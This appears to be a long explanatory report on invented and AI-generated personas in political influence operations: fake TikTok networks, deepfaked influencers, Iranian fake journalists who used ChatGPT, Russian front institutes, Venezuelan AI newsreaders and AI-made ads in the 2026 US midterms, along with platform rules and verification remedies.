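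Unlike OnlyFans, the three platforms don't require the account holder to be the person on screen, so a novelist could run an account for a labelled fictional character on any of them. This seems right to me, but it means that the rules depend on the operator's intent and on labelling. A platform can't see intent, and it often fails to notice when a label is missing.

### Forty nurses with one operator

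The rules are much stricter when one person runs forty invented nurses from forty towns. TikTok's definition of a covert influence operation required a network of accounts that work together to mislead people and "try to strategically influence public discussion". Its examples included "Accounts coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue". An operator who runs such a network fits both the definition and the example, even if they want the candidate to lose.

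The 304 accounts fit the example better than the definition. They promoted Trump and hid that they were connected, but if their operators only wanted followers, the operators weren't trying to influence public discussion, even if the accounts did influence it. TikTok's spam rule against "Using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content" covered that case. TikTok could ban the accounts under either rule and could also ban any new accounts the same people opened.

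Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour no longer depends on motive. It once depended partly on whether the operators "Primarily seek to manipulate public debate", so someone running forty personas like Emily Hart to sell T-shirts could have argued that sales were the main aim. The current definition covers "particularly sophisticated" deception in which "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. Giving an avatar an American accent overnight might well count as such a method.

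Meta also defines foreign interference as coordinated inauthentic behaviour by people who are not in the same country as their audience, whether or not a government is involved. With forty accounts and somewhat better technique, Sam could have met that definition even if his only motive was to pay his tuition fees. The definition spares Meta from having to determine motives, and although it may sound excessive, the only penalty is that Meta removes the accounts.

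The revision also removed a reference to misleading people about "the popularity of content" from the policy's list of deceptions. That was the policy's most direct description of what would be wrong with forty nurses. Meta could probably reach the same result without it, because the nurses would still deceive users about the "identity" of an audience.

Platforms can also stop accounts from earning money on them. According to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* (2026), YouTube changed its monetization rules in July 2025 to deal better with inauthentic, repetitive videos, and Meta soon followed with measures against unoriginal content. Such measures should work best against the kind of spammer TikTok described. They don't affect operators paid by a sponsor, and they have little effect on those who sell artwork on another website.

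An operator can avoid the rules about AI by hiring people. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported on "ghost creators" who reached millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised videos attacking Democrats. The faces belonged to paid actors, so a rule requiring labels on AI-made faces would not apply. If each actor appears under their own name, they may not be using a false identity either. Viewers could still be wrong about how many people independently hold the opinion, the same mistake the 304 accounts encouraged.

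### How often platforms catch them

TikTok says it removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026 and has labelled over 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to Search Engine Journal. The labels come from creators, from TikTok's invisible watermarks and from Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching a record of how a file was made. But creators' labels depend on their honesty, the watermarks depend on creators using TikTok's own tools, and Content Credentials help only when the tool that made the video supports them.

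TikTok doesn't report how much it missed alongside either of its totals. Many of the 304 accounts are examples of what it missed, since its detection had left them up until journalists asked about them. The figures are compatible with these accounts being a tiny remnant of a much larger batch that TikTok had already caught, but also with TikTok having missed most of the batch.

*Stolen Faces* (Bridgman, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, provides a rare measurement of how often AI political videos are labeled. It examined a network of 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took video of real influencers and used AI to make them speak new lines about politics. TikTok's AI label appeared on only 4% of the videos made from real creators' footage, and the network disclosed AI use on none. The labeling rate for wholly invented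 people might be higher or lower. Most of each frame in these videos was genuine, which probably made the AI harder to detect, while a fully generated video contains more AI material to detect and may carry a watermark.

In July, TikTok announced tests of improved detection for "accounts dedicated to posting AI-generated spam" on sensitive topics, including politics and current events (ChannelX, 2026). It did not explain how it would define such accounts or what it would do about them. The McGill network started posting on 7 August with three active accounts and two videos a day, and by early November it had 157 active accounts and 108 videos a day. This shows how quickly a network could grow under the old system, but not that the new one failed, because TikTok may not have started its tests by then or may have been running them on other accounts.

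### Stolen faces, and people who can complain

The McGill network resembles the 304 accounts in nearly everything except whose faces it used. Between 7 August and 4 November 2026, its 257 TikTok accounts and 36 Instagram accounts posted 3,201 videos, which were played 22.1 million times. Most of the videos were about Canada, and the trade war with the United States accounted for 71% of the views. The most-played story, a fabricated "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, got 5.1 million plays. The period included Alberta's referendum, elections in Quebec and British Columbia, and the US midterms.

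An Instagram account named "Raven" shows how the method worked. The American creator Ashley Hetherington had posted a four-minute TikTok in June about dating as a Christian woman. Raven's operator took the first 21 seconds, redrew the lips to match an AI voice, and ran the clip forwards and backwards for 200 seconds while the voice talked about Canadian job losses, tariffs and Alberta. Bridgman and colleagues compared the two videos pixel by pixel. The hair and eyes matched closely, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.84 (1 would mean identical), while the mouth had a correlation of 0.61.

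Another account posted six reels made from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh, each with a different script. In one he said Canada's economy was collapsing, and in another that Canada was building a future beyond the United States. The network had no visible way of making money, which makes simple spam a less likely explanation, but the contradictory scripts make it hard to tell what the operators wanted people to believe. The operators were almost certainly outside North America. Activity dropped when it was night in East and Southeast Asia, and some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China.

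Raven, a young woman with opinions about tariffs, would have deceived a viewer who had never heard of Hetherington about as much as the invented women at the racetrack did. But Hetherington is a real person, and researchers could prove that Raven's video was fake because the original exists. They have no original to compare with the redhead at the basketball court, so they have to infer that she is fake from copied captions, odd grammar and a face that keeps changing.

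Real people also have followers who can alert them to fakes, whereas the redhead is invented and there is no one to alert. Serapio (2026) reported in *AI deepfakes use Canadian influencers’ faces to spread political disinformation* that Cole Bennett, a 29-year-old with hundreds of thousands of followers who posts about politics in Alberta, Canada and the United States, learned about the fakes of himself in October because his followers sent them to him. He said that some of them showed his face while an AI voice spoke lines he had never said.

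When the network began, TikTok's rules gave Bennett clear grounds for a complaint. If he counted as a private figure, nobody could use his likeness without his consent, and if he counted as a public one, nobody could use AI to make him take political positions he hadn't taken. On 20 November 2026, ahead of elections in Europe next year, TikTok also launched a deepfake-detection tool for public figures worldwide, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) and Euronews' *TikTok rolls out deepfake detection tool for public figures* (2026). An influencer of Bennett's size might or might not qualify for the tool, and an invented person can't sign up for it.

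The evidence doesn't yet show that victims get fakes removed while invented people stay up. All 293 accounts were still active on 11 November, three months after the network started, although real people had grounds to complain. TikTok was removing the 304 accounts in April, although no real person had grounds to complain. Outside investigators found both networks, and the outcomes may have differed because the Times asked TikTok about its list before publishing. A victim gives a platform a reason to act, but someone still has to connect the accounts to one another, and Bennett could report only the videos that his followers happened to see.

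### Checks on who runs an account

Since detecting AI-generated faces works badly, platforms could instead give viewers information about the account, most simply where it is based. Instagram labelled Raven as based in China, and X's information page listed "Anna Blackwell", the account that reused Foster's pictures, as based in Nigeria. A location label helps viewers check the claim, made by most of the 304 accounts, that the speaker lived in a US state, and it works whether the face is stolen, invented or real.

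Location labels have limits. A viewer has to look for the label, and the fake Canadian news spread widely with at least one such label in place. An operator can route a connection through another country or hire someone who lives there. A location label also would not expose an American contractor who runs forty invented nurses from an office in Ohio.

A label that shows only a country poses little risk to most anonymous speakers, because so many people live in each one. The nurse who fears her next employer can stay anonymous even if viewers learn that she's in the United States. The risk could be greater for an exile who posts about the country she fled. Her label would show her as a foreigner meddling in its politics, which is probably what its government already calls her. People who hide their location to get around censorship could also end up with a false label.

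Identity verification goes further because the platform asks for an official document, perhaps with a live picture to match, and keeps the name private. Sam could still have verified himself and run Emily Hart, unless the platform also required the account holder to look like the character, as OnlyFans does. But he could not easily have run forty such accounts, and Instagram could have kept him out after banning the first. The real nurse, though, would also have to give her name to a company that might leak it or be ordered by a court to hand it over. She might reasonably decide not to post, and nobody would know the rule was the reason.

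Researchers have proposed personhood credentials to avoid that choice. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is one real human being, and it doesn't include a name. The process has two steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, and then issues one.
2. When the holder opens an account, their device uses cryptography to prove to the website that it has a valid credential, without revealing which one. The website receives a code that is always the same for that person on that site and different on every other site.

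The website can therefore refuse a person extra accounts, but it can't learn who the person is, and two websites can't compare codes to find out that they have the same user. If the system works as designed, even the issuer can't tell which accounts people have opened with its credentials.

With such a system, running forty invented nurses would take forty people. That addresses the false consensus directly, unlike an AI label or a location. It wouldn't stop someone from running a single invented nurse, because the operator is a real person and can prove it. It also wouldn't stop someone from paying forty people to lend their credentials. Judging by Tani's ghost creators, people will rent out their faces for political videos, so presumably some would rent out a code that nobody can trace to them.

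A credential would burden anonymous speakers less than identity verification, but the burden would fall on people who have few alternatives. Someone without papers may not be able to get one, and a dissident may not want to ask her own government for one, even if engineers assure her that nobody can link it to her posts. A limit of one account per person would also end some harmless uses. TikTok has let people keep several accounts for purposes such as fan content or creative expression, and a writer can use three pseudonyms without deceiving anyone who matters. A site could allow each person a handful of accounts and still prevent anyone from running hundreds. Bans would also be much harder to escape, which is useful when they are justified but quite bad for people banned by mistake.

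A credential would show that the frightened nurse is a person, which a generated face can't. It wouldn't show that she is a nurse or that she ever worked at that hospital, and her story depends on both. To establish those facts, she needs someone who can check her payslips and keep her name private, as reporters have traditionally done.

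## Seven invented journalists in real news outlets

Newspapers don't always check who has sent them an opinion column. Between July 2025 and October 2026, roughly a dozen online outlets published almost 100 articles under the names of seven freelance journalists who did not exist. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* made this public on 8 October 2026. It described an influence operation, apparently run from Iran, that the company calls Bogus Bylines. The operators had used OpenAI's ChatGPT to polish the articles and write to editors.

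### The bylines and the letters to editors

The seven names were Ervin B. Hoskins, Michael Harrison, Noah Lamington, Alice Johnson, Jenny Williams, Sophia Gonzalez and Ericka Feusier. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that most were supposedly American, though Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand, and that their short biographies mentioned an interest in international affairs, human rights and conflict. The operators had ChatGPT write Harrison's professional biography. Each persona had a growing list of publications, and several had social media accounts. Hoskins was on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

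The operators gave ChatGPT a long draft in English and asked how well it met a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested revisions, and once the operators had approved them, they asked for a covering email to the editor. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR for *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that AI was more than a shortcut because it helped the operators write English that legitimate outlets would publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years ago. The Wolf News scripts, by comparison, would probably not have got past an editor.

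Most of the articles were about the war between the United States and Iran, and they became more frequent from March 2026, after the war broke out. OpenAI did not name the outlets, but reporters found several by searching for the bylines. Middle East Monitor, based in the UK, had published at least 21 articles by four of the seven, according to NBC News figures cited by NPR. Hoskins also posted on Daily Kos, a progressive American site. OpenAI put the number of outlets at roughly a dozen, while Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Washington Post story, gives at least 20. The difference may come from how one counts reprints.

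### How the operation came to light

Unlike the outlets' editors, OpenAI could see the operators' instructions. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators typed mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

Other evidence came from the social media platforms. Hoskins described himself as "an American freelance writer", but X's information page showed that his account connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram placed his account in Iran, according to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Both accounts are now gone, so the remaining evidence is screenshots that OpenAI supplied. In March, Meta had already stopped an Iranian influence campaign that used the name Michael Harrison, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

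OpenAI had banned all the ChatGPT accounts by August, and Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account the same month, but the latest article by one of the seven invented journalists appeared in October. An outlet may have been slow to publish or have reprinted an older piece, or the operators may have switched to another AI tool. Editors had no public warning about most of the seven until OpenAI published its report.

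OpenAI could not say who ran the operation, but thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's campaign for a paying client. That would help explain why the operators' internal reports, which Iran Journal describes, measured success by how many people had viewed the posts they commented under, regardless of whether anyone noticed the comments. OpenAI called this measure misleading. The client, if there was one, may have been among the people deceived.

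### Why the articles rated 4 and the comments 2

OpenAI rated the operation's articles 4 and its social media comments 2 on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, created the scale, which grades a message mainly by where it spreads. A 2 can mean that posts appeared on several platforms without spreading beyond the operation's own accounts. A message reaches 4 when it leaves social media and appears in established media, and 5 when a celebrity or politician amplifies it.

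The operators posted the comments in batches, in Persian and English, often minutes apart. They portrayed Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, the United States as the aggressor and Israel as an untrustworthy ally, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). They also sent more than two dozen bursts of hostile replies to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in the UK. The comments stayed near the bottom because most got a few likes at best, many of them from the operation's other accounts.

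The articles, however, appeared in outlets that already had readers, and some of those outlets promoted them on their own social media pages. One had almost two million Facebook followers in August. That is enough for a 4, but the rating doesn't measure how many people read the articles or agreed with them. *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* (何, 2026) reports that most of the stories drew little response on social media. A column in a small weekly also rates much the same as one in a national daily, so the gap between 2 and 4 probably exaggerates the difference in influence.

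The articles still rated well above the five operations, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, that OpenAI had reported on two years earlier, in May 2024. None of those scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). An Iranian operation from later that year is a closer comparison because it also produced long articles. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) traced the operation's articles to five websites and its comments to more than a dozen fake personas on X. Microsoft had already linked some of those websites to the operation. The operators could publish anything on such sites, but readers had no reason to trust the sites.

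OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). These are only the operations that used ChatGPT and got caught, so the pattern may not hold for other influence operations.

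### What an editor's trust was worth

Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help propagandists produce content, but that they would still struggle without a way to put it before people "in a way that seems credible". An editor who accepts their article gives them that way.

The Washington Post, as Mina recounts, traced how one Hoskins column reached the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida. The column warned Americans about the consequences of the war with Iran. The paper's publisher, David Adlerstein, received it from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with material for years. He found it thoughtful and right for his readers, and he did not check who Hoskins was because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known that Hoskins was invented.

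Nobody in this chain behaved unreasonably. Adlerstein relied on a supplier with a good record, and his readers relied on him. But each step made Hoskins look better established without anyone learning more about him. The next editor to search for him would find earlier articles and several social media profiles that agreed with one another. That editor might take publication in three outlets as three independent checks, when perhaps nobody had checked.

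Daily Kos is a different case because Hoskins posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication. A reader who noticed this had no more reason to trust Hoskins than any other stranger online. The section's rules prohibit "Pretending to be someone you're not", which seems to cover an invented person as well as a stolen identity. His posts were still up when NPR published its story.

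As Mina points out, the articles' arguments were not necessarily false. Plenty of real Americans opposed the war, and some must have written columns much like Hoskins's. But his readers thought he was a fellow American worried about their country, so they could not allow for the interests of a writer working for the other side. Learning that the author is fake may do little to weaken a column that relies on published facts, but it does more to weaken one that relies on the author's standing as a worried citizen, as it would the nurse's story.

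Invented journalists can also deceive the people they write about. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes The Wire by Acutus, an American site that emailed real people for comment under fake bylines. (A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise unlimited money.) The site itself had created the reporters, so its editors could not have caught them. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, investigated the site after one recipient of its loaded questions became suspicious. An AI-detection tool classed 69% of the site's articles as entirely machine-generated, though such tools make mistakes.

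### What the outlets could have checked

An editor who checked the location on Hoskins's Instagram profile would have seen that it was Iran. The check is free and takes a minute, but it would not have helped with a persona that had no Instagram profile, and the operators could have hidden their location there too. It can also mislead, since a real American freelancer might be reporting from the region.

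Searching for a contributor's name is of limited use. "Michael Harrison" must belong to thousands of people, so the fact that Meta removed one in March would hardly count against another. Previous articles and matching profiles may be the same operator's work. An outlet does better to ask for something the operator didn't create, such as the number of an editor who has met the writer, or the name of a former employer whose contact details the outlet looks up itself. A live video call would also have made the deception harder, although better face-generation tools have weakened that test. Paying contributors into a bank account in their own name would give an outlet another record, but many small outlets pay nothing for opinion pieces.

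Checks like these would cause the most trouble for writers who have good reasons to hide their names. An Iranian who writes from Tehran against the government is in a similar position to the frightened nurse. An editor can learn the real name, or hear from someone who knows it, and tell readers that the byline is a pseudonym. Hoskins would have failed that test because no real writer behind him could truthfully claim his background. But small outlets may not have time to do this for every column.

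PeaceVoice responded by tightening its rules on AI-generated submissions, an understandable step that addresses the smaller part of the problem. The operators supplied drafts and used ChatGPT to improve them, as many honest writers do, especially in a second language. A column written without AI and signed "Ervin B. Hoskins" would have deceived readers just as much. An AI-use disclaimer would not have prevented the deception, because readers could learn that a chatbot had edited the text and still believe that the American who signed it was real.

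### No victim behind the seven bylines

No reporting has identified a real writer whose identity the operators took. Real women named Alice Johnson surely exist, but the operators did not pose as any of them, and none would recognise the biography as hers. The articles were also plain text, which most deepfake laws don't cover. US law on foreign political activity might apply to whoever paid for the articles, but nobody has identified a sponsor.

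In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the AI assistant Claude, reported an operation that shows the difference. Its operator gave Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing, as Mina describes. The operator then used the results in conversations with people who, Anthropic says, did not know they were talking to an AI-assisted imitation. This is impersonation even though it involves only text. Like Cole Bennett, whose face appeared in the fake videos about Canada, the activist has grounds to complain.

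### Real academics at an invented institute

A fake institution can also lend authority to an argument. In August 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia and had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that the institute's website published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia, along with reports attacking Western governments. One article called Germany's former governing alliance, known in Germany as the traffic-light coalition, the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, so a machine had probably translated the phrase.

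The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts. OpenAI found that its models had not produced the articles on the institute's site, and that 34 of the 36 it sampled were copied from elsewhere. The site credited an article on migration, which three other people had written, to Kate Howell, whom it presented as an expert at the Migration Policy Institute. Howell is an Australian professor of food chemistry, and the site used a real photograph of her.

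The seven journalists were invented, but the institute used the names of real people, who could object. It listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the institute also listed people at the Council who had never agreed to appear. Crediting Howell with an article she did not write comes close to impersonation. A deepfake law would not help her, because nobody had altered her photograph with AI. She would have to rely on rules about false attribution or the use of her name and picture.

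OpenAI put the campaign at the lower end of category 3, meaning it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real audiences. Its posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The big names and copied papers made the institute look respectable but didn't bring it many readers.

### Real researchers with an invented boss

Dark Clark, the other operation in OpenAI's October report, used real people more effectively. It originated in Russia and aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region, through an invented woman, Mia Clark, the centre's supposed head. They also used ChatGPT to handle staff pay and hiring.

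The centre's employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. They did their research in good faith, and much of what the centre published seems to have been their own work. An editor who telephoned one of them would have reached a real researcher who answered honestly but was wrong about the employer. The checks that would expose Hoskins would therefore fail here, as would a personhood credential. An editor would have to ask who owned the centre and where its money came from. The employees also had more at stake than most readers, because they had given their names and working time to an organisation that misled them about its purpose.

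OpenAI rated Dark Clark a 5, its highest rating so far, but probably not because of the invented boss. The operators claimed in reports to their superiors that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

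The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims of impact at face value. If this claim is true, the story rated 5 began with an email impersonating a real public body, which would have had grounds to complain.

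## Invented presenters, party characters and voters in campaign ads

The operators of Bogus Bylines used invented journalists to hide their identities from editors and readers. In Venezuela in 2024, real journalists had invented newsreaders present their work so that the police could not identify them, and the newsreaders announced that they were artificial.

### Two newsreaders the police could not arrest

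President Nicolás Maduro and the opposition both claimed to have won Venezuela's election on 28 July 2024. The protests that followed led to at least 27 deaths and 2,400 arrests, according to the Reuters article *Venezuela's newest news agency says AI anchors protect reporters amid government crackdown* (2024). Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, counted at least ten journalists arrested since mid-June. Eight were still in prison in early September, on charges that included terrorism.

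Latin America Reports' *Operation Retweet* describes Operación Retuit, which about a dozen independent outlets launched on 13 August. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, ran the project, which turned the outlets' verified reporting into short social media videos presented by two AI-generated newsreaders. El Pana, slang for "friend", sat on a stool in a flannel shirt and chinos, and his colleague was La Chama, "the girl". The project's name mocked Operación Tun Tun ("Operation Knock Knock"), the government's name for its crackdown.

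One of the presenters told viewers, "we want to let you know that we aren't real", according to The Week's *How AI is offering journalists protection from persecution in Venezuela*. Carlos Huertas, the director of Connectas, said it was no longer sensible for his colleagues to appear on camera.

The announcement did the project almost no harm, because viewers relied on El Pana only to read aloud. He didn't claim to have seen a protest or lost a job. The claims came from news organisations that existed before him and that viewers could look up. The invented nurse's accusation, by contrast, depends on her having worked at the hospital.

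The avatars did not protect the people who gathered the news, and Huertas said colleagues still out reporting faced much more risk. Some outlets were already publishing articles without bylines, which hides a writer just as well, but the avatars let the outlets make video with a human face. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* (2024) explains that this mattered because the government controlled the large newspapers and broadcasters to some degree.

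According to the same article, government-sponsored campaigns had used AI newsreaders to spread fake news a year earlier. Venezuelan viewers therefore could not tell from El Pana's appearance whether he was presenting real news or fake news. Anyone could also have made a counterfeit El Pana, so a viewer's best protection was to check that a video came from one of the outlets' own accounts. El Venezolano News reported that the project later won a King of Spain journalism prize.

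### A meme and a party supporter

Amelia, a British character, began in a game meant to steer teenagers away from extremism. Shout Out UK, a media literacy organisation, made the game with money from Prevent, the government's counter-extremism programme. In the game, Amelia was a purple-haired student who tried to draw the player into anti-immigration activism. In January 2026 people on the right took a liking to her and used AI tools to make pictures and videos in which she waved the Union Jack and warned about immigration. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency in her name.

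People who knew the joke, that a character from a government-funded warning had become a heroine, did not need to be told that this Amelia was invented. A stranger who came across one of the more realistic videos might have taken her for an ordinary young woman with strong opinions. Amelia also has no single operator. A platform can ban an account that posts her, as Instagram banned Emily Hart's, but hundreds of other people can go on making her.

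Larissa Wagner was more like Hart. She was an AI-generated young woman who posted in support of the far-right party Alternative for Germany around the 2025 federal election, and whoever ran the account stayed anonymous. Even followers who knew she was artificial couldn't tell whether a hobbyist, the party or someone abroad was writing her posts. Disclosing that a persona is AI-made doesn't reveal who runs it. Viewers of El Pana, by contrast, knew which organisations were behind him.

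### Why Indian campaigners made their fakes obvious

*Generative Propaganda* examines the reasons for such choices through interviews with 35 people in Taiwan around its January 2024 election and 37 in India just after its national election that June. The Indian group included consultants, influencers and advertisers who made political content. The Taiwanese group consisted of fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who track propaganda, so the study gives the makers' own reasons only for India.

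It sorts AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, had a candidate's picture made "more cartoony" so that viewers would see it was AI-generated. He thought that people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real". Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI start-up, began adding a visible watermark after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused an outcry.

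Besides legal trouble, the creators worried about their reputations. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a social media marketing firm, said that his industry was small and that he would not get work again if people caught him doing something shady. An invented voter can't sue, so a campaign that uses one mainly risks its reputation.

The interviews contain less about invented people, but they suggest that their makers want variety. AI-generated newsreaders multiplied on YouTube just before Taiwan's election, and the researchers group them with posts that AI rewords so that copies seem independent. One Indian influencer explained that when captions are too alike, fact-checkers notice and say that somebody is paying for them. The 304 pro-Trump accounts had a similar telltale sign in their shared missing space. The researchers also found campaigners using AI to tailor videos to the audience's caste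 and occupation.

These people were describing their own work and had an obvious reason to sound scrupulous. Anyone who successfully hides AI use is also less likely to tell researchers about it. The study is good evidence that a campaign can persuade people with openly fake content, but weaker evidence of how many campaigns use hidden fakes.

### Counting AI-made ads in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns were also cautious until recently. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns worried the press and the public would react badly to generative AI. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's own AI images had helped make the practice seem normal.

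The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, began counting AI-made ads in 2026. Its first count appears in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reports the third.

| Date of count | Ads | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
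|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

In the 2024 election cycle the project had found less than $50,000 of such spending. After the 2026 midterms, the journalism institute Poynter put the total at $187 million, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Spending on all campaign advertising was more than $10 billion by late October (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*), so the AI-made ads accounted for less than 2% of it.

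In Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republicans said AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. The same would be true for Democrats, but they paid for only 12% of the ads in the October count. Greenwood notes that Republican consultants were also more likely than Democratic ones to report using AI every day.

The project's staff look for AI-made ads in news reports, search for ads that carry a disclaimer, and watch for suspicious visuals, which they then confirm. They take the spending figures from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising. They say the result is an undercount. The true share of AI-made ads with a disclaimer is probably below 27%, because ads that announce their use of AI are easy to find, while subtle ones without a notice may be missed.

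For a similar reason, the fall from 48% to 27% doesn't prove that campaigns became less honest. In May the project's coders had just started, so the first list drew heavily on news stories and labelled ads. As the coders worked through more ads, they would have added unlabelled ones even if campaigns had not changed their behaviour.

In the September count, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, an average of about $550,000 per unlabelled ad and $350,000 per labelled one. Not all of the unlabelled ads broke a law, because only 30 states required some sort of disclaimer when political ads used AI.

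### Faked opponents and invented people

The ads that drew the most attention faked an opponent. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate in Texas, ran one showing an AI-made version of his Democratic rival, James Talarico, at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ad used things Talarico had really said, but changed some of the wording and removed context. *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to put opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. An ad in Maine showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

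All of these ads depict identifiable people, so a law with a real-person requirement could apply to them, but whether it does may depend on how seriously viewers take the picture. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Senator John Cornyn posted an AI-made video, with no disclosure, that showed Wesley Hunt, a rival for the Republican nomination, as a "show dog". Viewers presumably didn't need a notice to know that the image wasn't real. In New York, state Democrats asked officials to investigate a Republican candidate for governor over a missing label, and he replied that his ad was satire.

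The Wesleyan totals don't separate these ads from ads with invented voters, workers or criminals, so they don't show how common the second kind was. The project's method probably misses more of the second kind. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said the team can catch obvious deepfakes such as the one in Maine but misses less obvious uses of AI. An invented voter is among the least obvious uses, because no journalist will recognise her and no opponent will complain that he never said the words in the ad.

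In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted an AI-made video titled "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani", in which a shoplifter and other invented offenders supported his rival. The video also included a fake Mamdani. The campaign quickly deleted it and said that a junior staff member had posted an unfinished draft by mistake. Mamdani had grounds to complain about the use of his likeness, but the invented offenders impersonated no one. Critics objected most to the video's racial stereotypes, which an impersonation rule does not address because it protects only individuals from false depictions.

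New Zealand's National Party confirmed in 2023 that it had used AI-generated people in social media attack ads, including two nurses and a group of robbers storming a jewellery shop. Unlike the nurse in the earlier example, these nurses had no names and told no stories. They represented nurses in general, like models in a stock photograph, so a voter who later learned that they were artificial would have had little reason to change any belief about New Zealand's hospitals.

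Voters may be less forgiving. In a poll by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something he never said. 84% also said that a campaign should not use AI to generate a voice that sounds like its own candidate. That candidate has agreed to the imitation, so these voters seem to object on their own behalf. If so, many would presumably object to an invented supporter too, though Greenwood mentions no poll question about one.

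### AI-made voters and paid actors

Campaigns invented voters long before AI. In 1993 the American health insurance industry attacked President Clinton's health plan with television ads in which actors played Harry and Louise, a couple worrying about the plan at home. Stock footage has misled viewers as well. An early Trump ad for the 2016 election showed people streaming across a border while the narrator promised a wall along the Mexican border, but the footage came from Morocco.

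Suppose a woman in a campaign ad says that she can't afford her groceries any more. She could be played by an actress who may have no trouble paying for groceries, or an AI model could have generated her, with no real person on screen. In both cases a scriptwriter wrote the line, and the viewer can check elsewhere whether food has become less affordable. A viewer who accepts the actress has little reason to feel cheated by the AI-generated character.

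An actress in scrubs who gives a false name and says she has worked on a ward for nineteen years misleads people as much as an AI-generated nurse making the same claims, but an AI-use disclaimer would apply only to the generated nurse.

One practical difference between actors and generated characters is that hiring actors leaves evidence that others can find. In 2010, a casting call for a Republican ad in West Virginia's Senate race asked for people with a "hicky" blue-collar look. The call became public, and the party withdrew the ad. An actress can also refuse a part or talk to a reporter afterwards. A generated voter has no agent, colleagues on set or other credits, so only the people behind the ad know how she was created.

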